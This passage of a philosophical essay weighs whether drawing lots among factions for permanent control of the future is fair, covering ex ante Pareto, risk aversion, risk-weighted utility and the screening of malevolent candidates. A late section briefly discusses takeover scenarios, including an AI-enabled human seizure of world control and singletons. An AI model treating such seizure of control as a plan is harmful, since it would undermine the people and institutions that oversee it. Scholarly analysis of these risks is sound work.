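4. But an impartial evaluator thinks it equally good whether Ann or Bob is the one who gets 1. The draw's result is then as good as that of outright rule on heads and also on tails, so by dominance the two prospects are equally good. This contradicts step 3.

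Utilitarians avoid the conflict by giving up inequality aversion. People who want equal chances give up dominance, and Fleurbaey gives up ex ante Pareto when a risk creates winners and losers.

Fleurbaey imagines that the climate is about to change in one of two ways. Either high latitudes gain and low latitudes suffer, or the reverse, and in both cases the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without the change. Yet if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be as high as before. An evaluator who gives up dominance and looks only at expected utilities must then judge the change harmless, despite knowing that the final distribution will be much worse.

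Giving up ex ante Pareto means sometimes rejecting an option that everyone prefers. Adler and Sanchirico show that any method that applies a concern for equality to final results will conflict with unanimous preferences in some situations, whatever formula it uses. In their main example, one policy gives 900 units of well-being to either Janet or John, each with probability 1/2, and another gives each of them 400. Each expects 450 from the gamble and would choose it. If they start from zero, the square-root formula values the gamble at 225 and the equal division at 400.

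Fleurbaey keeps as much of ex ante Pareto as he can. He requires the evaluator to follow people's preferences when nothing is uncertain and when everyone faces the same risk. By dominance, the evaluator can replace the result on heads with an equal division that is just as good, and do the same for tails. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the evaluator must rank prospects by the expected utility that everyone now shares, which is Fleurbaey's criterion.

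### Judging with full information

The main argument for overriding a unanimous preference is that the preference rests on ignorance. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes a stranger, Teresa, who can give one of two medicines to two children, Adam and Bill, who will otherwise go blind. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The other preserves one child's excellent vision (1) and leaves the other child severely impaired (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get the better outcome.

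The risky medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would one who cared only about Bill. But suppose Teresa thinks that if she knew which child would do badly, she ought to choose the equal medicine for that child's sake. She can then reason that either Adam or Bill would be the unlucky one, and that she should choose the equal medicine in both cases, so she should choose it now. This reasoning relies on what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information: someone who knows how she would rightly rank two options whatever the facts turned out to be should already rank them that way.

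They add that an uninformed guardian's consent is worth little. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would harm Bill, she couldn't justify it to him by pointing out that his guardian, who didn't know, had approved. The same is true if she could easily have found out but chose not to.

The factions' choice between drawing from the hat and a council worth 25 to each has the same structure. After the draw, one faction will have 100 and the other four will have 10 each. An evaluator who thinks 25 for everyone is better can say so before the draw, because the only thing they don't know is which faction will win.

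The argument doesn't apply to the shared gamble. A person who knew how the coin would land would choose the gamble for heads and power-sharing for tails. The evaluator doesn't know how it will land, and so has no better guide than people's own attitudes to the risk. For a lottery over rulers, the principle therefore counts against the draw only to the extent that office brings private advantages to the winning side. It doesn't apply to the uncertainty about whether the winner will turn out wise or foolish.

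The argument also has a premise that a utilitarian will reject. Teresa must already believe that 0.8 for both children is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, although the second total is higher. Information alone can't establish this, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend it by appealing to the moral importance of helping the worse-off.

### Replies in favour of chances

One reply is that people have a right to take risks with their own lives. If all five factions understand the odds and want to draw, it seems high-handed to impose a council on them because four will later regret the draw. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that following an ill-informed wish may not promote anyone's autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and in their example Teresa rightfully controls the medicine.

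This second answer is weaker when applied to the factions, since no evaluator owns the future the way Teresa owns the medicine. But the factions don't own the future either. A faction may be entitled to gamble with its own position, but it is much less clear that its leaders may gamble with the lives of all their followers and descendants.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that an agent hired to serve people's expected interests may have good reason to do what they all want. Their practical example is the US Preventive Services Task Force, which in 2009 advised against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because it expected screening to do each woman slightly more harm than good. But routine screening would have helped the women who turned out to have undiagnosed cancer, who were among the worst off. A doctor advising one patient should consider her expected interests,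 but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also consider how health ends up distributed. By the same reasoning, a mediator working for the five factions might accept the hat even though an evaluator acting for everyone, including people not yet born, should refuse it.

Another reply, from Broome, is that having had a fair chance is part of the result. The Principle of Full Information allows this, but the evaluator must then decide how far having had a chance compensates those who lost the draw. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber study criteria of this kind, in which welfare after the draw can depend on people's earlier prospects and on what might have happened instead.

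Fleurbaey's 2006 paper offers a way to estimate how much the chance adds. Following a suggestion by Deschamps and Gevers, it counts the time before the toss as part of a person's life, during which hope has some value. If this period counts for a tenth of the whole, Bob's life is worth 0 under outright rule, while the loser's life under the draw is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The shared gamble gives both people either 0.95 or 0.05, an average of 0.5. An evaluator who cares only about the worse-off person then ranks the shared gamble above the draw and the draw above outright rule, the order many people find intuitive.

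On this account, the longer people wait for the result, the more their earlier hopes count. A draw for permanent control is about the weakest case for counting those hopes, because a few weeks or months of hope would be followed by centuries of rule, and people born after the draw would never have had that hope.

Ex ante Pareto is also unclear until we specify how to pick out the people concerned. Ann expects 0.5 from the draw, but the person described as "whoever loses" is certain to get 0. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual statement of the principle is incomplete, and that the more promising way to complete it is a strict one, on which a policy counts as better for everyone only if it is better for them under every way of picking them out. If those ways include descriptions such as "whoever loses", ex ante Pareto doesn't favour the hat over a council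 worth 25, because whoever loses the draw would do better under the council. The conflict with equality would then be less severe than it looks.

### People whom the gamble does not affect

Fleurbaey admits a more awkward problem with his own criterion. Suppose Ann and Bob both have 2, and Ann can toss a coin for 4 or 0. She is indifferent, and Bob keeps his 2 either way. With square roots, the equally distributed equivalent is about 2.91 on heads and 0.5 on tails. The average is 1.71, so under the criterion the toss is worse than both keeping 2. It is hard to see why Bob's presence should make Ann's gamble a bad one.

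Bob could be someone who has already died, since only the dead certainly face no risk, and there are a great many of them. If the evaluator includes the dead, the verdict on a risk that everyone in the future would share may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. If the evaluator leaves them out, the verdict may change as people die, even though the remaining risk has not. Fleurbaey calls this inconsistency over time "a deep rationality failure".

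A natural repair is to require that when one group shares a risk and everyone else is unaffected, the evaluator follows the group's preferences. But this brings back the utilitarian's indifference to inequality. Suppose Ann's toss gives her 4.05 or 0.05 while Bob keeps 2. She prefers this to a certain 2, so by the new requirement it is better than 2 for both. A shared gamble that gives both people 2.95 or 0.95 is worse than 2 for both, because its expected value is 1.95. Ann's toss must then be better than the shared gamble. Yet someone who dislikes inequality can think 2.95 for both is better than 4.05 and 2, and 0.95 for both is better than 0.05 and 2. Dominance then makes the shared gamble better than Ann's toss, which is a contradiction. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts both dominance and the new requirement must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities.

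This is a serious objection to using his criterion for long-term risks, but it does little to defend drawing a ruler from a hat. An evaluator comparing the hat with a council knows the final pattern of winners and losers in advance for both. Including the dead adds the same square roots to both totals, so the comparison doesn't change. The objection applies to the part of the gamble that everyone shares, which is whether the ruler will govern well.

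### What people choose in experiments

Economists have tested whether people value equal chances with a probabilistic version of the *dictator game*. In the standard game, one participant decides how to divide something with another, who has no say. In the probabilistic version, the prize cannot be divided, so the first participant divides the chance of winning it.

Saito reports an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni (2013), who offered 60 people three options: receive one euro, give one euro to the Red Cross, or let chance decide between the two with equal probability. A quarter of them, 15 people, let chance decide. He cites three other experiments in which a considerable number of participants also split the chances equally.

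Choosing a coin toss is hard to explain if people care only about final results. Someone who values keeping the euro more than giving it away should keep it, and someone who values giving it more should give it. A coin toss can't be better than both options, because its expected value lies between theirs. The 15 people may have placed some value on the equal chance itself, though some may have been indifferent or unable to decide.

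Saito's formula can be used to calculate how much a person must care about equal chances before they will toss a coin for a prize they could keep. Suppose a person loses 1 unit of utility for every unit by which someone else is ahead of them, and 0.6 for every unit by which they are ahead. Keeping a prize worth 1 gives this person 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and losing it to the other person gives −1. The toss is worth the average of these, −0.3, when judged by its results, and 0.5 when judged by equality of chances. If δ is the weight on equality of chances, the toss is worth 0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ) overall, which reaches 0.4 only if δ is at least 0.875. So a person who dislikes unequal results this much will toss the coin only if they give equality of chances at least seven times as much weight as equality of results.

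Researchers commonly assume these strengths of envy and guilt, but nobody measured them in the 60 people who chose about the euro. The Red Cross is also an odd rival, since few people envy a charity. And because Saito's formula is linear, it predicts that people will either keep the whole chance or share it equally.

The linearity causes another problem. In *Risks on Others*, Hamada and Hara (2020) ran an experiment on choices that expose other people to risk, and found consistent risk aversion that the leading linear models of inequality aversion can't explain. Saito's formula rates the shared gamble and power-sharing as equally good when their expected payoffs are the same, but people won't if they generally judge risks to others the way the participants did.

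The useful finding for a lottery over rulers is that some people will give up part of their expected gain for the sake of an even chance. In the euro experiment, this cost them 50 cents on average. We can infer little from this about what they would give up, or accept, if the winner were to govern them, because somebody who loses the toss for a euro is no poorer than before, doesn't have to obey the winner, and can leave when the session ends.

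The participants also have a stake in the outcome and can usually keep everything, so they are more like a faction that already holds control and is considering whether to risk it than like an impartial evaluator. In a closer test, people would choose between the draw and power-sharing on behalf of strangers, losses would last, and the winner would set the rules for later rounds. Even then, the factions would learn how many people might accept a draw, but not whether the evaluator should give up dominance or ex ante Pareto.

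## Weighing the risk: a sure share against a chance of everything

Even people who think a draw is fair may find it too risky. A participant gets either everything or very little, so the draw's appeal depends on how much better having everything is than having a modest share. The evaluator faces a different gamble, over how the whole future turns out, because everyone has to live with whoever wins. A person can be cautious about one gamble and relaxed about the other.

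### What a sure share is worth

Suppose N people can either divide all the world's resources equally or draw one name and give the winner everything. Each person gets 1/N of the resources on average either way. Let the utility of owning a share s be s^k, so that owning everything is worth 1 and owning nothing is worth 0. An equal share then has a utility of (1/N)^k, and a place in the draw has an expected utility of 1/N. The equal share is therefore worth N^(1 − k) times as much as the place in the draw.

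| k | Share compared with draw, 5 factions | Share compared with draw, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | about 89,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | about 10 times |
| 1 | the same | the same |
| 2 | one fifth | one eight-billionth |

When k is below 1, each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, so people are risk-averse. With eight billion people, even slight risk aversion makes the sure share much better than the draw. With five factions the difference is smaller, but still large enough to matter. If k is 0.5, a faction would give up its 20% chance of everything for any certain share above 4%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

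The right value of k depends on what people want the resources for. Comfort and good health require only limited resources, so k is low for people who want those. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may achieve twice as much with twice the resources, so their k is close to 1. k can exceed 1 if an aim requires the whole world, as when a faction wants everyone to live by its religion and sees little value in converting only a fifth of humanity.

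Most people have several kinds of aim. If someone's utility is partly a square root and partly proportional to resources, they will still choose the sure share, because it is far better for the first part and no worse for the second. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarises a January 2010 blog post by the programmer Wei Dai, who argued that most components of human values don't scale with the available resources. If that is right, an equal division would give most people most of what they want, and more resources could further only a few of their aims.

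In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask which policies would become more attractive, from many moral and political standpoints, if machines came to far surpass human abilities. They think that most people are risk-averse about both wealth and power. Because nobody yet knows who will build such machines or where, most people would benefit from agreeing now to share some of the gains, much as they benefit from insurance.

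They give the example that most people would much rather be sure of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. They conclude that power should stay fairly widely distributed, at least enough that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives.

People may choose the first option in the example because the life is their own, and not because power over a second or a tenth life would add less. So the example may not isolate risk aversion, even though both options give power over one life on average. It is good evidence that everyone should have guaranteed control over their own life, but weaker evidence about who should control everything else, such as resources that nobody has yet used. Allocating those by lot would be compatible with the example.

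Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a lottery over social positions. Each person draws a name from an urn containing everybody's names and takes over what the named person had. The poor would gain on average. But they note that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

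### A single world order and the chance of being dictator

In *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, Wei Dai (2010) compared a share with a chance to estimate the value of a *singleton*, a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Dai wanted to know whether it was better to work on making a singleton more likely or on becoming richer in a world without one. To weigh these options, Dai assumed that a singleton would be worth at least as much to an ordinary person as a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the entire universe.

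According to this argument, a world order that can't work out how to merge everyone's values can always fall back on a uniform random dictatorship, so any other arrangement it adopted would presumably be at least as good. In particular, equal shares would be better than the draw if people's utility rises less than in proportion to their resources.

Dai measured resources in bits of negentropy, a physical measure of usable order, and put the universe's supply at 10¹²⁰ bits. If utility is the square root of the number of bits, a one-in-five-billion chance of the whole supply is worth 2 × 10⁵⁰. A guaranteed five-billionth of the supply is worth 1.4 × 10⁵⁵, about 71,000 times as much. If utility is the logarithm of the number of bits, an equal share is worth about 92% as much as the whole supply, so winning everything would add little.

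One reader, Tim Tyler, objected that governments neither devote a country's resources to the wishes of a randomly chosen person nor try to merge everyone's values. Another commenter added that almost all the utility in Dai's calculation came from the hope of becoming dictator of the universe, and that once people accept this won't happen, "all that fictional utility evaporates". Dai replied that a singleton would not draw a name because it could do better by sharing.

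This reply works only if the singleton tries to serve everybody. A government that serves a small group could draw a name from the whole population, but it has no reason to, and its subjects may get much less than an equal chance would have been worth to them. So the objection seems right if the argument is read as a forecast.

The argument is more useful to people who are still deciding what world order to set up. If they would accept a fair draw for everything, and their utility rises less than in proportion to resources, they should prefer an equal division. The five factions are in this position. They may still have practical reasons to prefer the draw, since a division could be harder to agree on or enforce, but they can't defend it by pointing to the value of the chance.

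### What the winner leaves for everyone else

So far, we have assumed that the losers get nothing. This matters enormously when eight billion people are in the draw. Each person is almost certain to lose, so the draw is worth practically the same to them as living under a randomly chosen stranger. If k is 0.5, an equal share has a utility of only about 0.000011, on a scale where owning everything is worth 1. The draw would be better than equal shares if life under the stranger were worth any more than that.

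The winner could make up much of the difference by sharing a little. Suppose the winner keeps 99% of the resources and divides the other 1% equally among everyone. With square-root utility, each loser's portion is worth a tenth as much as an equal share, but still nearly 9,000 times as much as the chance of winning. With logarithmic utility and Dai's figures, it is worth about 98% as much as an equal share.

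Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that in a very rich future, reducing the chance of no generosity matters more than raising its average level. By their estimate, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. In an extreme case, it might hardly matter whether a super-rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. They use the term *epsilon-magnanimity* for a future that guarantees at least this small amount of generosity.

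A risk-averse participant should therefore worry most about winners who would give the losers nothing or try to harm them. The chance of such a winner depends on who may enter the draw. The factions could also reduce the danger by guaranteeing each faction a small share before the draw. With square-root utility, a draw in which the winner takes everything is worth 0.2 to each faction. If they first guarantee each faction 1% of the resources and draw for the other 95%, the arrangement is worth 0.2 × √0.96 + 0.8 × √0.01, or about 0.28. An equal division is still better, at about 0.45.

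Resources are only part of what is at stake, though. A ruler who paid everyone a comfortable income could still decide what they were allowed to say or whether they could have children. A guaranteed share makes up for losing the draw only if it includes some control over one's own life.

### People who would rather gamble

If k is 2, each of the five factions gets 0.04 from an equal share and 0.2 from the draw, so all of them would choose the draw. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2024) studied groups of people with such preferences in *Optimal sharing, equilibria, and welfare without risk aversion*. They call it a *jackpot allocation* when one person gets the whole prize and everyone else gets nothing.

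Their main theorem is that any division of a prize can be turned into a jackpot allocation that risk-seekers like at least as much, provided nobody's share is negative. Each person gets a chance of winning the whole prize equal to their share of it. If three people have 50%, 30% and 20% of the prize, they spin a wheel that gives them those chances of taking it all. Each person's average winnings equal their original share, but the risk is greater, which risk-seekers like.

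So when everyone strictly prefers risk, only jackpot allocations are ex ante efficient. If the size of the prize is also certain, every jackpot allocation is efficient, including one that gives faction A a 96% chance. A group of risk-seekers therefore has a good reason to hold a lottery, but efficiency gives them no reason to make the odds equal.

Lauzier and colleagues had to limit how much anyone could lose, because risk-seekers would otherwise keep raising the stakes and no best gamble would exist. In real life, factions that all love risk might also keep raising the stakes, betting their followers' freedom or safety once they had bet their wealth.

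An earlier theorem by Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson implies that risk-averse people, by contrast, can replace any allocation with one that all of them like at least as much and in which everyone's payoff rises and falls with the total. When the total is fixed, each person gets a fixed amount and has no reason to gamble.

Risk-seekers seem to be a minority. Lauzier and colleagues cite two experiments, and in each about 10% of the participants were risk-seekers. A group with a few risk-seekers can let them gamble without making everyone else do so. Suppose D and E have a k of 2 and the other factions are risk-averse. A, B and C can keep a fifth of the resources each, while D and E toss a coin for their combined two-fifths. This raises the expected utility of D and E from 0.04 to 0.08 each and takes nothing from the others.

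Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, so they don't fit either description. One explanation is that they treat small probabilities as larger than they are. They would treat a 1/8 chance as about 19%, according to a standard formula with a value researchers estimated from experiments. If their utility is proportional to the prize, they would prefer a 1/8 chance of all of it to a guaranteed eighth.

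Lauzier and colleagues found that the best way to divide a prize among such people depends on its size. For small prizes, where utility is roughly proportional to the amount, a group of eight or more can do best by gambling for the whole. For large enough prizes, everyone is better off with equal shares, provided that utility eventually levels off. They also showed that, under slightly different conditions, everyone prefers equal shares with a small raffle to equal shares alone.

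Permanent control of the future is about as large as a prize can be, so these results favour dividing it. Overweighting small chances wouldn't make a draw among all of humanity better than an equal share. The same formula weights a chance of one in eight billion as if it were about one in 11 million. With square-root utility, an equal share would still be worth about 120 times as much as the draw. Extending the formula to such tiny chances is speculative, but it would have to understate the weight by a factor of more than 100 to reverse the result.

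### The evaluator's gamble

Suppose that the evaluator doesn't mind who gets the office and cares only about how well the future goes for everyone. The draw might pick an excellent ruler, a mediocre one or a bad one:

| Ruler | Value of the future | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 | 0.1 |
| Mediocre | 10 | 0.6 |
| Bad | −20 | 0.3 |

The average value is 10 + 6 − 6 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about 33.

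Now suppose ten rulers, drawn independently, each control a tenth of the future, and the total value is the sum of what they achieve. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation falls to about 10, because good and bad rulers partly cancel out. The chance that the total is negative falls from 30% to about 16%, and the chance that all ten rulers are bad is about six in a million. The chance of reaching 100 almost disappears too, since all ten would have to be excellent.

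This works only if the rulers are independent. If they share an upbringing or an ideology, they may make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, the standard deviation falls only to about 24. The comparison also changes if good outcomes need unified control, because dividing power could then lower the average as well as the risk.

Whether dividing control among ten rulers makes each person safer depends on how they divide it. If each ruler has a territory and people can't move, the total outcome is less risky, but everyone still faces a 30% chance of living under a bad ruler. If each ruler controls one subject everywhere, such as health or education, each person's life depends on all ten, so individuals are safer too. But the rulers then depend more on one another, so their combined effect is less likely to be the sum of their separate results.

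An evaluator who follows expected utility theory and takes these values as utilities has no preference between one ruler and ten, since both average 10. Suppose there is also a cautious caretaker government that would certainly produce a value of 5. The same evaluator should prefer the draw to the caretaker, despite the 30% chance of a bad ruler.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that a rational person may choose differently. In *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that people may care about "global" properties of an action, such as its worst possible result, as well as the average. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* makes this precise. The weight of each result depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

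To calculate it, start with the worst result and add the possible improvements one at a time. The draw guarantees at least −20. It offers a 0.7 chance of gaining at least 30 more, and a 0.1 chance of gaining a further 90. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each improvement by its probability:

−20 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 10.

Buchak first applies a *risk function* to the probabilities. If the function squares them, the improvements count for less:

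−20 + 0.7² × 30 + 0.1² × 90 = −20 + 14.7 + 0.9 = −4.4.

Squaring the probabilities gives the average result if the draw were held twice and the worse result kept. An evaluator this cautious prefers the caretaker's certain 5 to the draw, although the draw is better on average. Ten independent rulers score about 4.2, so dividing control removes most, but not quite all, of the penalty.

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that a risk function that leaves probabilities unchanged gives ordinary expected utility, while one that takes their square roots describes someone who seeks risk. With square roots, the draw scores about 34.

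### Replies from expected utility theory

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the evaluator should account for how bad a bad ruler would be in the score itself. If −20 seems too high for such a future, the evaluator should lower it. The caretaker becomes better than the draw once the score for a bad ruler falls below about −37. But if −20 already counts everything bad about that future, giving it extra weight counts the same harm twice.

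Buchak's supporters needn't accept this. They can agree that −20 is exactly how bad the future would be and still think an evaluator may refuse to stake so much on a chance. Expected utility theory requires that a 10% chance of gaining 90 always make up for a certain loss of 9, and it isn't obvious that every reasonable person must agree.

A more serious objection is that risk weighting can make people change their minds for no good reason. One commenter on *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario* complains that whenever people stop maximising expected value, one can usually find cases where their behaviour looks wrong. The evaluator's choice is one such case.

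Suppose that the factions are still talking and have a 90% chance of agreeing on an arrangement worth 100. If they fail, the evaluator must choose between the draw and the caretaker. With squared probabilities, the two plans score as follows:

- Hold the draw if the talks fail: −20 + 0.97² × 30 + 0.91² × 90, or about 82.8.
- Appoint the caretaker if the talks fail: 5 + 0.9² × 95, or about 82.0.

The evaluator therefore plans to hold the draw. But if the talks fail, the caretaker scores 5 and the draw −4.4, so the evaluator abandons the plan, even though it already allowed for that failure and nothing else has changed. An evaluator who maximises expected utility would choose the draw both times.

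A cautious evaluator could make a plan and stick to it, like Machina's mother, who refused her son a second toss. This avoids the inconsistency, but only if the evaluator is willing to go through with a draw that now looks worse than the caretaker. The factions would also have to trust the evaluator to do this, and that trust would be hard to get when the draw is a last resort after failed talks.

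Another question is whose caution should count. Fleurbaey argued that when everyone shares a risk, the evaluator should follow the expected utility of the people who face it. If they would all accept the draw, an evaluator who refuses it imposes extra caution on them.

But an evaluator can be wary of the draw without giving up expected utility. In the example, the mediocre and bad rulers cancel out, so the average of 10 comes entirely from the 10% chance of an excellent one. If an excellent ruler were worth 50 instead of 100, the average would fall to 5, the same as the caretaker. Nobody could be very confident about how much an excellent ruler is worth. This uncertainty seems a better reason for caution than giving bad results special weight, because it needs no new theory of rational choice and the evaluator can check it by changing the numbers.

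### Equal risks and catastrophe

An evaluator who wants equal chances may have to accept a greater risk of disaster. Keeney (1980), *Equity and Public Risk*, examines this conflict in policies that put lives at risk. Suppose that under one policy, one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Another policy gives each of them an independent 0.5 risk of dying. The chances are now equal and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 1/4 chance that both people die, a 1/2 chance that only one does and a 1/4 chance that neither does.

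Suppose the evaluator judges policies only by the number of deaths, and let f(d) be the utility of d deaths. The second policy is better if

¼ f(0) + ½ f(1) + ¼ f(2) > f(1),

which simplifies to f(0) + f(2) > 2 f(1). So an evaluator who likes the change must also prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Keeney proved the general version, that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours more equal risks must also favour gambling with that number. Someone who is averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference.

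The conflict comes partly from judging everything by the number of deaths. An evaluator could value equal chances for their own sake and still dislike the 1/4 chance of losing both people, but would then have to decide how much extra danger equal chances are worth. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, took a step toward this approach by distinguishing ex ante from ex post equity.

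Keeney's result also assumes independent risks. If the two people's risks are connected, equal chances can go with any amount of danger, from none to the maximum. In each row of this table, both people have a 0.5 risk of dying:

| How chance decides | Correlation | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin decides which of them dies | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has a separate coin | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
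| One coin decides for both | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the chances are equal and exactly one person dies, as under the original policy, so the evaluator gives up no safety. In the last row, the chance of losing both people is twice as high as in Keeney's example. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* proves that for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation always makes the number of deaths more catastrophic, meaning more spread out around the same average.

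The same paper gives an example in which the individual risks change too. Two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A policy then moves 1/8 of the risk from the first person to the second, leaving each with 3/8. Depending on how the new risks are correlated, the chance that both die can fall to zero, stay at 1/8 or rise to 3/8. Nobody can tell whether the policy makes a catastrophe more likely just from knowing that it makes the risks equal.

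It isn't clear that people are averse to catastrophes. A 1982 reply to Keeney, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compares the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent risk of 1/N for every member. With 100 people, the second option has a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Most people questioned showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain loss. But Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, later reviewed studies of many kinds of social risk and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. So an evaluator who wants to be especially cautious about disasters can't assume that the public agrees.

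In a lottery over rulers, the office is like the first row of the table, and the shared consequences are like the last. The danger of a shared disaster would exist under any single ruler of uncertain quality, whether or not that ruler was chosen by lot.

An example from Gajdos and colleagues helps separate the two. A hurricane threatens two cities with 50 residents each. If the government spends its whole emergency budget on one city, that city is safe and the other has, say, a 20% chance of destruction. If it splits the budget, each city has a 10% chance, and the hurricane never destroys both. Either way, there is a 20% chance that exactly 50 people die. Splitting the budget equalizes everyone's risk without making a large number of deaths any more likely.

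If the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes the factions, appointing A and drawing a name both carry a 30% chance of a bad ruler, so the draw gives the factions equal chances without adding risk. If A is known to be safer, the draw does add risk. Suppose that A has a 10% chance of ruling badly and each of the other four has a 35% chance. Drawing a name instead of appointing A then raises the chance of a bad ruler from 10% to 30%, and all five factions face the extra risk.

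## Deciding who may be drawn, and how bad an unlucky draw could be

The list of candidates determines the chance of drawing a terrible ruler. The five factions have listed only themselves, but they could instead list everyone alive, or only people who had passed some test. Whichever list they use, a candidate who would use permanent control to do enormous harm is as likely to be drawn as anyone else on it.

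A few such candidates can spoil a draw that otherwise looks good. In the evaluator's earlier example, the average future was worth 10. If 1% of the candidates would produce a future worth −1,000, and the rest still averaged 10, the average for the whole draw would fall to −0.1.

### How common dangerous traits are

Nobody has measured how many people would be catastrophic rulers. The nearest figures come from research on personality disorders. People with psychopathy feel little remorse and deceive others easily, often while seeming charming and normal. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5% have it. The estimate varied widely with the measure, from 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist or its short version to 5.4%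 in the others, which mostly used questionnaires.

Narcissistic personality disorder combines a sense of superiority with a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Gawda (2026), in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, reports an average prevalence of 1.23% in Western countries and no sign of an increase since the 1980s. Estimates again depend on the scoring rules, and the figure from one large American survey fell from 6.2% to 1% when it was recalculated under different rules.

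So 1% is a convenient figure for calculations, but it isn't an estimate of how many people would be catastrophic rulers. Psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree, and its prevalence depends on where researchers draw the line. People can also fall above that line without ever committing a crime, or make terrible rulers despite falling below it.

### Whether contests favour the wrong people

People who compete for power are not a random sample of the population. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic people often rise to power. They point out that dictators with these traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

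A rare trait could be much more common among winners than in the population. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 would be catastrophic rulers, and that each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to seek control and win it. The chance that one of them wins is then (10 × 10)/(10 × 10 + 990), or about 9%.

The factor of ten is invented, and the evidence for any particular factor is thin. Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in samples from companies and other organisations, compared with 1.9% in community samples. But the first figure comes from three samples totalling 668 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. One sample consisted of purchasing and supply staff, and another came from an advertising agency where almost half the participants were junior employees, so the figure is weak evidence about heads of state.

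Followers may add to the problem. PsyPost's *Highly dominant individuals are endorsed as leaders* (2023) reports a study in which people supported highly dominant leaders when the threat of conflict and disorder was high, but not when it was low. Five factions in a stand-off over the future face a very high threat, so each may have chosen a harsher leader than it would want in calmer times.

Tom Davidson makes a similar argument about AI in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note. He thinks people differ enormously in how moral they are, and that anyone willing to take over the world is likely to be less moral than average. He expects such people to have more "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). But he acknowledges that people with these traits often behave badly because they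 gain from it. A ruler with secure control and great wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people, and might behave better than while seeking power.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the post *How to make the future better*, has also said that a global dictator would probably have worse values than is ideal. Wei Dai questioned this in a comment on the post. Dai accepted that past struggles for power favoured ruthless people, but thought a takeover that relied on AI might require less political manoeuvring and desire to dominate others, and more technical foresight and awareness of the stakes. Dai was therefore unsure that the winner would have worse values than the average person, whose values Dai also rates poorly, and objected to comparing a dictator with an ideal.

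Dai's first point is plausible for someone who builds the most powerful AI system, but less convincing for someone who then uses the system to take control from everyone else. Taking control requires a willingness to override other people, whatever skills it took to build the system. Dai's second point is more troubling for supporters of a lottery. If ordinary people's values are poor, drawing a name from the whole population may avoid the worst rulers without producing a good one. Davidson partly agrees, since he thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards.

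Drawing lots does little to solve this problem for the five factions, because each qualified for the draw by coming close to control. If each faction's leader has a 9% chance of being catastrophic, so does the winner. Restricting the lottery to contenders also gives everyone else a reason to become a contender. Opening the draw to everybody would remove that incentive, but the factions may not agree to it, because they would give up nearly all of their chance of winning.

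### What a screen can do

Suppose a test removes 80% of the people who would be catastrophic rulers and wrongly removes 10% of everybody else. If 10 out of 1,000 people would be catastrophic rulers, the test leaves 2 of them and 891 others. The chance of drawing a catastrophic ruler falls from 1 in 100 to 2 in 893, or about 1 in 450. The table compares this with the same test applied to the people who seek control.

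| Pool | Chance of a catastrophic ruler without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 0.22% |
| People who seek control | 9.2% | 2.2% |

Even with screening, a contest is more than twice as dangerous as an unscreened draw from everyone. If a catastrophic future is worth −1,000, adding the screening test to the draw from everyone raises its average value from just below zero to about 7.7.

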